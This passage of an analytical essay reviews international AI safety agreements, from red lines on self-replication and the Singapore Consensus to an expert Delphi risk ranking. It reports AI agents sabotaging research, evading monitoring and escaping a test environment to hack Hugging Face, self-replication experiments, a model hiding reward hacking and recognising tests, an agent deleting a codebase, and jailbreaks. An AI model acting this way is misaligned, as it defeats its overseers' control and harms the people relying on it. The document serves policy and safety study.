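"Explicit human approval" could mean that a company's managers approve every experiment, every new model, or a whole year of automated research in a single meeting. The phrase "approval and assistance" is also ambiguous. If a chief executive approves a research programme and AI agents then do all the work, the programme has human approval but no human assistance. Whether it crosses the line depends on whether the phrase requires both or only approval.

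The wording also forbids the ability to self-replicate, so a system could break the rule without ever copying itself outside a laboratory. According to AIwire's *AI Scientists From China Warn AI Has Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2025), researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai found that language models from Meta and Alibaba could replicate themselves without human help. The models arguably crossed the Beijing red line because they had this ability, but one could object that an experimenter who sets up such a test has in effect approved the copying. No institution had the authority to decide. Meta and Alibaba had also released these models for anyone to download, so nobody could have shut down all the copies as the 2023 statement required.

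### The workshop

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) addressed the missing definition in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. The Safe AI Forum had held a two-day workshop for 20 people from universities, industry, civil society and policymaking in several jurisdictions. The paper's 13 authors include staff of the Safe AI Forum, Redwood Research, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University, and two of the Fudan researchers. They wrote that the criteria for meaningful human approval were unclear, and that few people had analysed how automated AI research could go wrong.

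They describe two kinds of danger. One is that competition could push companies to let AI agents do most of their research, and agents with goals of their own could then sabotage it. The agents might plant harmful material in the data that trains the next model, falsify safety experiments, or fail to report bad behaviour by another AI they were assigned to check. They might also use the company's computers for unauthorised projects, such as finding ways to escape monitoring. A rogue employee could cause similar harm.

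The other danger is that AI agents could improve AI so quickly that governments learn about a new ability to design weapons only after it has spread. A stolen or escaped system would also be more dangerous than one today, because it could keep improving after it left the company. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the spread of AI can help defenders and prevent power from concentrating in a few hands, but they recommend caution until society has shown that it can withstand catastrophic attacks.

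The group agreed on four measures, each with a deadline set by what AI can do rather than by a date:

| What developers should do | By the time AI agents can | To prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and establish that they are safe | Automate most internal research and engineering | Sabotage of safety work |
| Have robust tools to detect internal agents that seriously misuse computing power | Automate most internal research and engineering | Unauthorised projects by AI agents |
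| Quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research | Dramatically accelerate progress towards catastrophic abilities | Governments reacting too late |
| Keep outsiders, employees and AI systems from stealing critical AI software | Dramatically accelerate progress towards catastrophic abilities | Dangerous systems spreading and improving |

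Agents "automate most internal research and engineering" when a company would lose more productivity by giving them up than by laying off half of its researchers and software engineers. If losing half of those staff would cut research output by 40%, the company reaches the threshold once giving up the agents would cut output by more than 40%. No company will try either, so companies would have to estimate both losses, for example from how much code the agents write and how useful staff find them.

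The threshold for the last two measures has four conditions. AI agents must be able to improve themselves or other systems quickly, for instance within a year. The result must be able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The process must require less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and no more human help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could give. AI may never meet these conditions, and the paper proposes no way to measure them. The limit on computing power is also so high that a system could cross the threshold while needing 50 times what a leading company uses for training. Hardly any thief could afford that much, so such a system would be of limited use to whoever stole it.

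### What "general agreement" meant

According to Clymer and colleagues, the participants reached "a general agreement" on how the risks might arise, the two thresholds and the four recommendations. The paper reports no vote and no dissent, so a reader cannot tell whether all 20 people backed every measure or some kept doubts to themselves. At Asilomar, FLI had at least counted supporters and required 90% support. The thresholds are "communication tools, not triggers for action", and the recommendations are not binding.

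It was easier to agree because nobody had to accept that the danger was likely. Clymer and colleagues call the idea of rapid self-improvement speculative and say they are highly uncertain about it. As with the research agenda of 2015, a doubter could accept the precautions if they were easy enough to adopt, but the paper estimates that defending AI software against the most capable attackers would take years of work and go far beyond what leading companies were doing.

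The four measures also don't define human approval. The one about understanding comes closest, since nobody can meaningfully approve a training run they don't understand. The group added that developers should not let AI systems judge safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. The scientists in Beijing had wanted no AI system to be able to improve itself unaided, but the workshop participants expected that companies might soon want such systems and asked them to prepare.

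### The measures in 2026

The preparation may have started too late. Clymer and colleagues estimated that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so they would not be ready until after April 2027. They also projected that by early 2027 AI agents might complete programming tasks that take a person a full working week. The METR figures cited by GO-Science imply that the length of tasks agents can complete had been doubling roughly every three months. At that pace, it would have reached 40 hours around July 2026.

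Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI, but not in the way US*, describes American developers as "hyper-focused" on using AI systems to develop better ones, and says their leaders think progress may soon take off. If managers have approved this work, the companies can argue that they are respecting the Beijing red line.

How the four measures stand is partly a matter of judgement:

- Reporting to governments is partly met. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers report to the EU's AI Office, which is not the home government of an American company, and the proposed American reporting rule has lost its legal basis.
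- Detection is partly met at best. In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The measure asks for detection rather than prevention, so a lot depends on how soon OpenAI noticed. But tools that let hundreds of agents get as far as another company's systems are hardly robust.
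- Security is probably unmet, if the workshop was right that it would take years. The US government has also accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. This requires no stolen software, so even perfect protection of the kind the workshop recommended would not stop it.
- Understanding has no pass mark. Any company can maintain that its staff understand how its models are trained and tested, and the paper gives outsiders no way to check.

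The workshop's influence on China is easier to trace than its influence on American companies. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, published a framework for managing severe AI risks. It includes red lines and early-warning indicators for uncontrolled autonomous AI research, and the laboratory tested 18 leading models against the framework's indicators. Yawen Duan, who co-wrote the workshop's paper, led the work on the framework, according to MATS's *Safe AI Forum*. Some of this may have happened without the workshop, since Concordia AI reports that the laboratory's director had proposed warning lines and red lines in 2024, before the workshop's paper appeared.

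### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded, led the campaign, as The Verge Today reports. The signers included 10 Nobel laureates, as well as scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). The campaign later counted more than 300 prominent supporters and over 90 organisations.

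The Global Call had far more supporters than any IDAIS statement, but its demand was less definite. According to Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines*, it gives possible examples, such as bans on designing biological weapons, on mass surveillance and on AI that impersonates people, and leaves the choice to governments. Leaving the choice to governments was a return to the position of 2023.

Participants at a later meeting in Athens tried to be more specific. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) groups their proposals into seven areas, from loss of control and cyberattacks to child safety and human rights. The proposals drew notable support but "do not represent full consensus among participants". The report is franker about this than most such reports, and the lack of consensus suggests that agreement gets harder once people have to set specific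 limits.

Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in the consultations for a United Nations dialogue on AI in 2026, while most others put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. By late September, the United States and China had agreed to keep talking about AI safety, but this falls far short of a binding list of prohibitions.

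### Can scientists agree on behalf of rivals?

Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that governments will never fully agree on what AI safety means, because their values differ, and that official talks cannot escape politics. It supports meetings between scientists, who are more used to admitting uncertainty and being challenged. Guest and colleagues add that American and Chinese developers may each skip a safety measure because they expect the other side to skip it. If both know that leading experts in the other country are worried too, they are less likely to see restraint as a sacrifice only they would make.

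People usually cite the Pugwash conferences as evidence that such dialogues can work. Gardels credits Pugwash with influencing several arms control treaties, and hopes that "disinterested scientists" can now counterbalance the companies. But Gardels is connected to the dialogues, as a co-founder of the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, and the signers there included the chief scientist of Zhipu and a researcher at Anthropic. The comparison is also limited because Pugwash dealt with nuclear weapons, whose effects no government doubted.

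Participants in the Dialogues speak only for themselves, but some have close ties to government. Fu Ying, who signed three of the statements, is a former Chinese diplomat, and several of the Chinese institutions depend on state money and advise the government. These ties give the group a route to officials, but they may also limit what Chinese participants can say, as Guest and colleagues point out, and leave others unsure how to interpret their words. IDAIS reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines in 2024, but that does not commit them to anything. Chatham House warns that politicians can also blame independent experts or reframe their advice to suit their own purposes.

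Chan gives a stronger reason for doubt. Chinese companies and policymakers think that runaway self-improvement is technologically a long way off, partly because they have less computing power. They worry more about deepfakes, social instability and chatbots that create psychological dependence. If so, the Chinese signers are not typical of Chinese decision-makers, and their agreement with Western colleagues is partly a selection effect, since the guide had advised organisers to invite people who were keen to improve AI safety. But Chinese leaders do talk about control. Premier Li Qiang argued in Shanghai in 2025 that AI should always remain under human control, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes an official text on keeping the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments".

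Even the term "red line" can mean different things. Ji reports in *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government 'red lines'* that Chinese government advisers have used it for limits that would protect jobs and data. An official who supports red lines in that sense has not endorsed a ban on AI that improves itself.

Better tests would expose such differences, which is one reason to develop them. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University, Dong wants scientists from several countries to work out which abilities to test and how to check the results without revealing trade secrets. Dong adds that expecting verification to remove politics would be naive, since somebody still has to decide where the red lines go. The Safe AI Forum now works on some of these problems, including how Chinese and Western institutions could recognise each other's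 tests and report serious incidents.

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. This would partly answer Hadfield's question about whom to call. The Straits Times reports doubts that either side would use the system, because they distrust each other and the companies that build the models are not involved.

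## The Singapore Consensus of 2025 and 2026

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, three of the four scientists who convened the International Dialogues on AI Safety, also helped plan a larger meeting in Singapore in April 2025. They asked participants only to say which technical research would help make AI safe, an easier task than agreeing on red lines. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, neither of which has had a signatory at the Dialogues. The meeting produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, and a second meeting in May 2026 led to a new edition.

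### How the committee wrote the first text

Singapore's government hosted the meeting, and a committee of eight planned it. The committee included Bengio, Russell and Zhang, as well as Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Dawn Song of Berkeley and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. According to *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the committee compiled a draft from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio chairs, and from more than a dozen research agendas by companies, government institutes and academics. Every participant received the draft and could comment in writing or in person. The writers revised it several times, aiming to keep points of "broad consensus".

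The meeting took place on 26 April and the text came out on 8 May, so much of it was probably written beforehand. Drafting in advance is efficient, but it gives the committee a lot of influence, because people reading a draft are more likely to correct a paragraph than to ask why a topic is included. The text includes several committee members' own projects, such as Bengio's "Scientist AI", which would estimate whether another system's planned action is harmful, and "assistance games", an approach Russell has worked on in which an AI has to infer what a person wants. Most surveys of the field would mention these respected ideas, but nobody had to show that they deserved a place more than rival ideas did.

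The Singapore Consensus also avoids arguments about words. Researchers use "alignment", for example, in several incompatible ways. Its glossary explains what each term means in the document, without claiming that these definitions are better than anyone else's.

### Three areas of research

Song and colleagues divide the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. The aim is several layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses.

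Risk assessment means finding out how likely and how severe a harm is. One unsolved problem is how to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Testers can prove that an ability exists by getting the model to use it, but if they fail, they may have asked in the wrong way. One model consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, and researchers discovered this only after the model was released. Song and colleagues want more reliable ways to draw out harmful abilities, and more efficient ways to detect those that are rare or that a model suppresses.

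Development covers deciding what a system should do, building it and checking the result. A central difficulty is reward hacking, in which a system earns a good score without doing what its developers wanted. One model wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning and then passed the tests on its programming work without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them. A better training method would have to change the model's behavior without teaching it to hide its intentions.

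Control means monitoring a system in use and intervening when something goes wrong. This gets harder once the system is more capable than its overseers. Researchers are studying whether a weaker judge can reach the truth by listening to two strong systems debate, or whether each AI in a chain can supervise the next, slightly stronger one. Song and colleagues want researchers to estimate how reliable such arrangements are. If each of a chain's four links worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about 66% of the time.

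### Research that rivals can share

Song and colleagues say that technical solutions are not enough to make AI safe, but the text leaves out AI policy, which made agreement much easier. An engineer at an American company and a Chinese official can both want a better test for hidden abilities. They may disagree about who has to use the test, who may see the results and what should happen to a model that fails, but they can agree on the text without settling those questions.

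Song and colleagues also argue that competitors have a selfish reason to cooperate on some research, just as Boeing and Airbus work together on aviation safety. They call such topics "areas of mutual interest" and cite *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which Bengio co-wrote. That paper describes four risks of working with a rival: the research could make AI in general more capable, help the rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software. Rivals have managed such risks before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing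 weapons secrets.

Incident reports pass this test fairly well. In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. A developer reporting this kind of accident could explain what access the agent had, what it was trying to do and which safeguard failed, so that other developers could fix the same weakness. They would not learn how to train a better model, and the companies would not have to build anything together that one of them could sabotage. A report might describe a flaw that attackers could still exploit, but the developer could withhold those details until everyone had fixed it. Song and colleagues list shared records of serious incidents as an area of mutual interest.

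Methods for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities are not suitable for sharing between countries. To find out whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon, testers need to know which of its answers are right, and governments keep that knowledge secret. A technique that gets more dangerous help out of a model would also work for a terrorist. Bucknall and colleagues warn that tests for chemical, biological and nuclear abilities could leak sensitive information, and they consider shared protocols and ways to verify agreements more suitable for cooperation. Song and colleagues write that a country may want to warn others that a new model poses a global risk of criminal misuse, but that the country's methods for eliciting more dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share.

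The argument from mutual interest applies to only part of the agenda, because some safety research also makes products better. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers made chatbots both safer and more useful, and a country that is ahead may not want to share such a method with its rival. A researcher can agree that such work is valuable and still oppose any cooperation on it.

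### What changed in a year

The second meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, and the new text came out in July. According to *International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026), a page by IMDA, the Singaporean agency that helped organise both meetings, the aim was to take account of more capable models, the spread of AI agents, and growing misuse such as scams, cyberattacks and sexual images. The steering committee grew to 14 and now included Andrew Yao, the fourth convener of the Dialogues, and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei contributed for the first time.

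| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | More than 100, from 11 countries | More than 100, from 13 countries |
| Main areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three, plus societal resilience |
| Open-weight models | Mainly a passage on resistance to tampering | A section of their own |
| Models that recognise tests | A brief mention | A practical problem that has made some results unreliable |
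| AI agents | One of several kinds of system | A companion report with ten principles |
| Guidance for officials | None separate from the research agenda | Research priorities for seven policy areas |

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) made societal resilience a separate area because attempts to prevent harm were not working well enough. Resilience had been a short passage in the chapter on control. It now includes tracking how AI spreads, responding to incidents, and strengthening defences that do not depend on the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

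Misuse comes first among the new priorities. Several developers had reported that their tests could no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. In one competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products. Bengio and colleagues want better measurements of how much a model helps an attacker, and tools that let defenders repair software faster.

Open-weight models were by then only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Anyone running an open-weight model can switch off outside filters and train the model to stop refusing requests. One promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In one experiment, a model trained without text about biological hazards was over ten times as resistant to learning that material later as models with safeguards added after the initial training. Researchers do not yet know which other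 abilities this works for.

The third new priority is AI that resists oversight. When the testing organisation Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not consider the results reliable evidence of its alignment. Developers had also begun using AI to supervise other AI inside their companies, including in safety tests. The 2026 edition therefore calls for tests that models cannot distinguish from real use, and for ways to check the AI supervisors. It also calls for research into how plausible and how close an unmanageable "intelligence explosion" is, a question the 2025 text did not include.

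In 2025, Song and colleagues treated research on supervising stronger systems as a promising part of control. Bengio and colleagues still recommend it, but warn that it could increase the danger if companies use it to build systems that people can no longer monitor. This warning is more useful than most additions to the list because it gives funders a reason to ask what a project is for.

The boundary between research and policy also became harder to maintain. Bengio and colleagues still say that the Consensus is not a policy document, but they ask governments to get more information from developers and argue that a race between the great powers is in no population's interest. They also write that existing methods could have prevented some of the past year's incidents. For sexual images of children, for instance, they consider the science comparatively mature and think the main obstacle is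 getting companies to adopt common standards. More research will not remove that obstacle. Leaving out policy had helped people to agree, but it also excluded what had become the main problem for some harms.

### Ten principles for AI agents

The companion report deals with agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Its ten principles are:

| Principle | What it requires |
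|---|---|
| Least privilege | An agent has only the access that its current task needs |
| Traceable identity | Others can tell which agent acted, and for whom |
| Auditability | Logs that are hard to falsify record the agent's actions |
| Validated deployment | Developers test the agent and release it in stages |
| Adversarial resilience | The agent withstands attacks, including attacks through its tools |
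| Multi-agent stability | Errors do not spread and grow as agents interact |
| Runtime assurance | Monitoring detects and contains unexpected behaviour |
| Interruptibility | People can stop the agent and, where possible, undo what it did |
| Legibility | People can follow how the agent reached a decision |
| Human oversight | A person reviews high-stakes or irreversible actions |

Least privilege shows how the principles work. An agent booking a flight may need a calendar and a limited means of payment, but not the user's whole mailbox, and it should lose access to the payment method after booking. The agent's developer has to build these restrictions, the business that uses the agent has to set them correctly, and the cloud provider has to supply an isolated environment. Huawei's cloud division has warned that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, runs with all of its user's permissions,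 so an attacker who takes over the agent controls the computer.

Bengio and colleagues looked for agreement differently here, by comparing government guidance with what developers were doing. They treated it as a sign of convergence when several organizations had adopted a principle separately. Official bodies in the United States, China and Singapore all recommend least privilege, and Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek run agents in isolated environments. This is better evidence of agreement than a list of names, because following a principle takes a company effort. But least privilege is an old rule of computer security, so it would be surprising if anyone had rejected it. Bengio and colleagues found that practice was much less settled for groups of interacting agents.

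Some of the principles are hard to follow even for people who accept them. Users who have to approve many actions may start approving them without checking. Experienced users more often let agents act without approving each action, although they also interrupt them more often. The report does not cover agents that work exactly as their developers built them but pursue the wrong goals, the danger that first brought much of the AI safety community together.

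### What the contributors agreed to

Neither edition mentions a vote, a threshold or a count of supporters. Under Asilomar's 90% rule, participants could get text removed if enough of them objected. In Singapore, the writers tried to include the topics that participants suggested, so they could often satisfy someone by adding a paragraph.

The 2025 text lists the conference participants at the front. They gave their views as individuals, not for their employers. An OpenAI researcher's name therefore does not commit OpenAI to anything or show that the researcher supports every passage. The signers of the Dialogues' statements endorsed a page or two of specific demands, whereas few people who commented on part of a long research agenda would expect to be held to all of it.

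The 2025 text does record one important disagreement among experts, over whether AI might escape human control within several years. Some considered it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because it would be so severe. They could still agree that researchers should measure the risk better. The 2026 edition drops this passage and refers instead to "credible fears in the scientific community" that some AI systems may soon behave like invasive species on the internet. Contributors' views may have moved closer together, but the new edition gives no evidence of this.

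Bengio and colleagues report a "high level of agreement among the contributors on priorities", but acknowledge that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the research. Both statements can be true if people agreed on which topics belong on the list but not on their order. In a document about priorities, however, the order matters a great deal. The 2025 edition has about 25 numbered topics and does not rank them. The organisers' website, SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), describes the need for research areas "broadly agreed to be valuable". That standard is easy to meet, since a person can consider a topic valuable without wanting to spend the next million dollars on it.

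The 2026 edition is more selective, listing the research that experts consider most urgent in each of seven policy areas, such as cyberattacks, child safety and loss of control. It does not compare the areas with one another, so a foundation that can fund only one of two listed items, such as better DNA screening or better tests of deceptive models, gets no advice on which to choose.

### The mood after Paris

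Many participants came to Singapore discouraged. The French hosts of an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025 had focused on economic benefits and largely set aside the dangers that worry safety researchers. Tegmark told AFP (published in the Malay Mail) that the mood in Singapore was "exactly the opposite of Paris" and that many people told him they had "gotten their mojo back". Bengio spoke of global convergence on the technical challenges. Xue Lan told Euronews (2025) that the text was a promising sign "in an era of geopolitical fragmentation".

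All three had helped to plan the meeting, so they were not neutral witnesses. Tegmark went further than the text when he said, "The Americans and the Chinese agree." Researchers from both countries had agreed, as individuals, on what to study, but their governments had not agreed on anything in Singapore. Still, the relief was probably real. People who had watched politicians lose interest in their subject had just spent a day with more than a hundred others who took it seriously, including some from the companies building the technology.

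Tegmark hoped that research would eventually produce political will. He recalled that Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan took nuclear winter seriously without living through one. Scientists had given those leaders a specific finding, that smoke from burning cities could darken and cool the planet. The Singapore Consensus, however, is mostly a list of questions, so it will have a similar effect only if somebody answers one of them.

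### Who acted on it

In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from IMDA described the 2025 text as a research roadmap, a common language for governments and a "living document". As the last description implied, the text was later updated in a second edition. The officials did not announce money for the research or say who would carry it out.

The clearest sign of interest from funders is a June 2026 announcement on safety research for interacting agents, which Bengio and colleagues cite in the companion report. The organisations behind it included Google DeepMind, the foundation Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA, and people from all three had taken part in the first Singapore meeting. The 2025 text covered the topic, but the Cooperative AI Foundation, also behind the announcement, had published a report on it before the meeting, so the Consensus may have helped but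 was hardly the origin of the idea. The Consensus also asked for more money overall, but in July 2026 the writers said that investment in AI's abilities continued to outpace safety efforts.

Governments have done some of the recommended joint work. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) appears on the AI safety institute's website alongside tests the institute ran with its South Korean counterpart. The two institutes gave agents 12 realistic office and customer-service tasks and found that an agent could complete a task correctly while mishandling private data. Such joint testing goes beyond what Bucknall and colleagues call coordination, in which countries pursue the same goals separately. It is also much easier for Singapore and South Korea than for the United States and China.

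Evidence that companies changed course is weaker. Much of the companion report describes what they were already doing, so the companies influenced the report more than it influenced them. In July 2026, the month the report came out, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a testing environment hacked Hugging Face. Isolating agents was widely accepted by then, but a leading company had still not managed to do it reliably.

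Singapore has used similar ideas in its diplomacy. In September 2026, foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan suggested that countries could start with scientific cooperation even when they disagree about how to govern AI, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*. Another minister, Tan Kiat How, said that countries need not regulate AI in the same way to agree on tests, safeguards and incident reports, according to The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026). On 28 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed a small pilot in which interested countries would report AI incidents and learn from them, as airlines do. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* links the proposal to the recent break-ins by AI agents. Both editions of the Consensus recommend shared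 incident reports and make the same comparison with aviation. The break-ins may have influenced the proposal more than the Consensus did, but officials who wanted a proposal that rival countries could accept could find one in the Consensus.

Agreement on policy remains harder to get. On 21 September 2026, Singapore, the European Union and 19 other countries called for international oversight of the most advanced AI and suggested exploring a new institution to set standards. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Singapore was the only Asian country in the group and that neither the United States nor China joined. Americans and Chinese had contributed to both editions of the Consensus, but as individuals and on a subject that required no action from their governments.

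## The MIT Delphi study and other expert rankings

The contributors to the Singapore Consensus agreed on which research topics were worth listing, but not on how to rank them. Researchers who want a ranking usually send out questionnaires instead of holding a conference. The largest recent ranking, by MIT FutureTech (a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology) and the University of Queensland, covers 24 kinds of AI risk. Other teams have ranked AI security projects and asked experts which safety practices companies should adopt.

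### Three rounds of anonymous answers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts gave their first answers in September 2025. In October they saw charts of everyone's ratings and the reasons people had written down, with a summary by a language model, and could revise their answers. They could revise them again in November. Comments were anonymous, so no opinion carried extra weight because of its author's reputation.

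The team invited people it knew of from conferences, publications and professional referrals, and participants could nominate colleagues. Of the 826 people invited in these ways, 163 (about 20%) completed the survey. The rest of the panel apparently came through professional networks and a public form where people could nominate themselves. Every panelist needed either two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk.

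The panel was broader than the AI safety community. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, it included staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes, government policymakers, and risk managers from banks and other large companies. But 79% of those who gave their region were in North America or Europe, and only nine people said they worked at a leading AI company. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis.

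The recruitment method probably raised the estimates, because worried people are more likely to volunteer. Participants also rated only the risks they knew well, and someone who has spent years studying disinformation presumably considers it serious. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

Of the 272 participants, 58 (21%) dropped out before finishing all three rounds. In the later rounds, the online form was pre-filled with each person's earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easiest to leave them unchanged. The paper reports the panel's ratings but doesn't analyse how they changed between rounds, so it doesn't show whether other people's reasons persuaded anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute had tracked such changes in its 2022 tournament.

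### Eighteen risks above 10%

The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into categories such as toxic content, fraud, unemployment and AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk in their field, experts distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they expected it to be over the five years to September 2030. Harm was catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to society, such as a global collapse of democracy. The tournament had used a far higher threshold, the death of more than 10% of humanity.

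Participants did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they already do but take no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the results for the five risks with the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Risk | Experts in this field | Average severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe with mitigations |
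|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

The severity scores are so close that their order means little. The estimates of catastrophe are also imprecise. For weapons and cyberattacks, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from 15.1% to 27.5%.

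Under business as usual, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, all 24 stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

The figure for competition fell by about ten percentage points, more than half its original value. This might mean that policy would be especially effective against it, but Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only briefly, so one expert may have imagined voluntary guidelines while another imagined strict laws. They also did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so a government can learn from the study what worries the experts, but not where more spending would do the most good.

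Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk management standards, including American dam safety guidelines, would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. The comparison is fair if the panel's estimates are about right. Engineers can check their estimates for dams against past failures, but the panel's figures, Saeri and colleagues write, "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

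### Why the probabilities cannot be added

If eighteen risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 85%. Adding the probabilities would give 180%, but no probability can exceed 100%.

The risk categories are not independent, because a single disaster can belong to several. Suppose a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus that kills two million people. This would count as both AI used as a weapon and AI with dangerous capabilities. If the developer released the model too early to beat a rival, and regulators had no power to stop it, the disaster would also count as competition and governance failure. In the extreme case, every catastrophe would involve dangerous capabilities, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be only 21.5%.

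The averages are therefore consistent with an overall risk from 21.5% to near certainty. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the overall figure, and they warn readers not to infer a high one from the 18 results.

The overlap also complicates the ranking. Competition between developers is mostly a cause of other harms, so ranking it against cyberattacks compares a cause with a harm it can lead to. A funder who took the list literally might split money between two stages of the same chain of events.

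### Agreement on responsibility and scattered concerns

The experts also rated how vulnerable various groups are to each risk and how responsible those groups are for dealing with it. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and enough experts chose the median itself. The required share is more than 60% in the main text and more than 50% in the supplement, so it is hard to tell what threshold the team had fixed in advance.

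By this standard, the panel often agreed. It considered users and the general public the most vulnerable, and assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. One expert compared the developers to social media platforms, saying it is better to intervene with the platforms than with the individual users who spread falsehoods. Another objected that holding knife-makers responsible for stabbings would lead them to make blunt knives. Saeri and colleagues point out that such disagreements are mostly about values, so more data will not settle them.

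The study applied no threshold to the estimates of catastrophe, because experts gave a spread of probabilities rather than a single rating. Saeri and colleagues report that the panel disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. The study's best-known numbers are therefore averages of widely differing opinions.

The disagreement is easier to see in a simpler question, which asked every participant, whatever their field, to name up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5% of the lists, so the top concern was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been by chance.

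The two rankings also differ on excessive reliance on AI, which came eighth among the concerns but twentieth by severity. Only specialists rated its severity, while all participants could name it as a concern, and some of them may have been thinking of harms that the severity scale captures poorly.

### Wording and averages

Small changes in the scale could have changed the headline result. The team first set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after a trial with six experts because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. The level below catastrophic ends at $10 billion, so the change left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion outside both levels.

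The published scale also leaves unclear whether to count losses per event, per year or over the whole period. One expert thought that even with mitigations it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year. Over five years that comes to $100 billion, so the same forecast losses could be rated catastrophic or not, depending on how the expert counted them.

Another participant asked what the harm should be compared with. Some statistical formulas overestimate how well certain patients' kidneys work, which can keep those patients from getting transplants, and some die waiting. But if the alternative is a blood test that their insurance won't cover, they might have missed the transplant anyway. An expert who counts all the deaths will give a much higher rating than one who counts only those a better method would have prevented.

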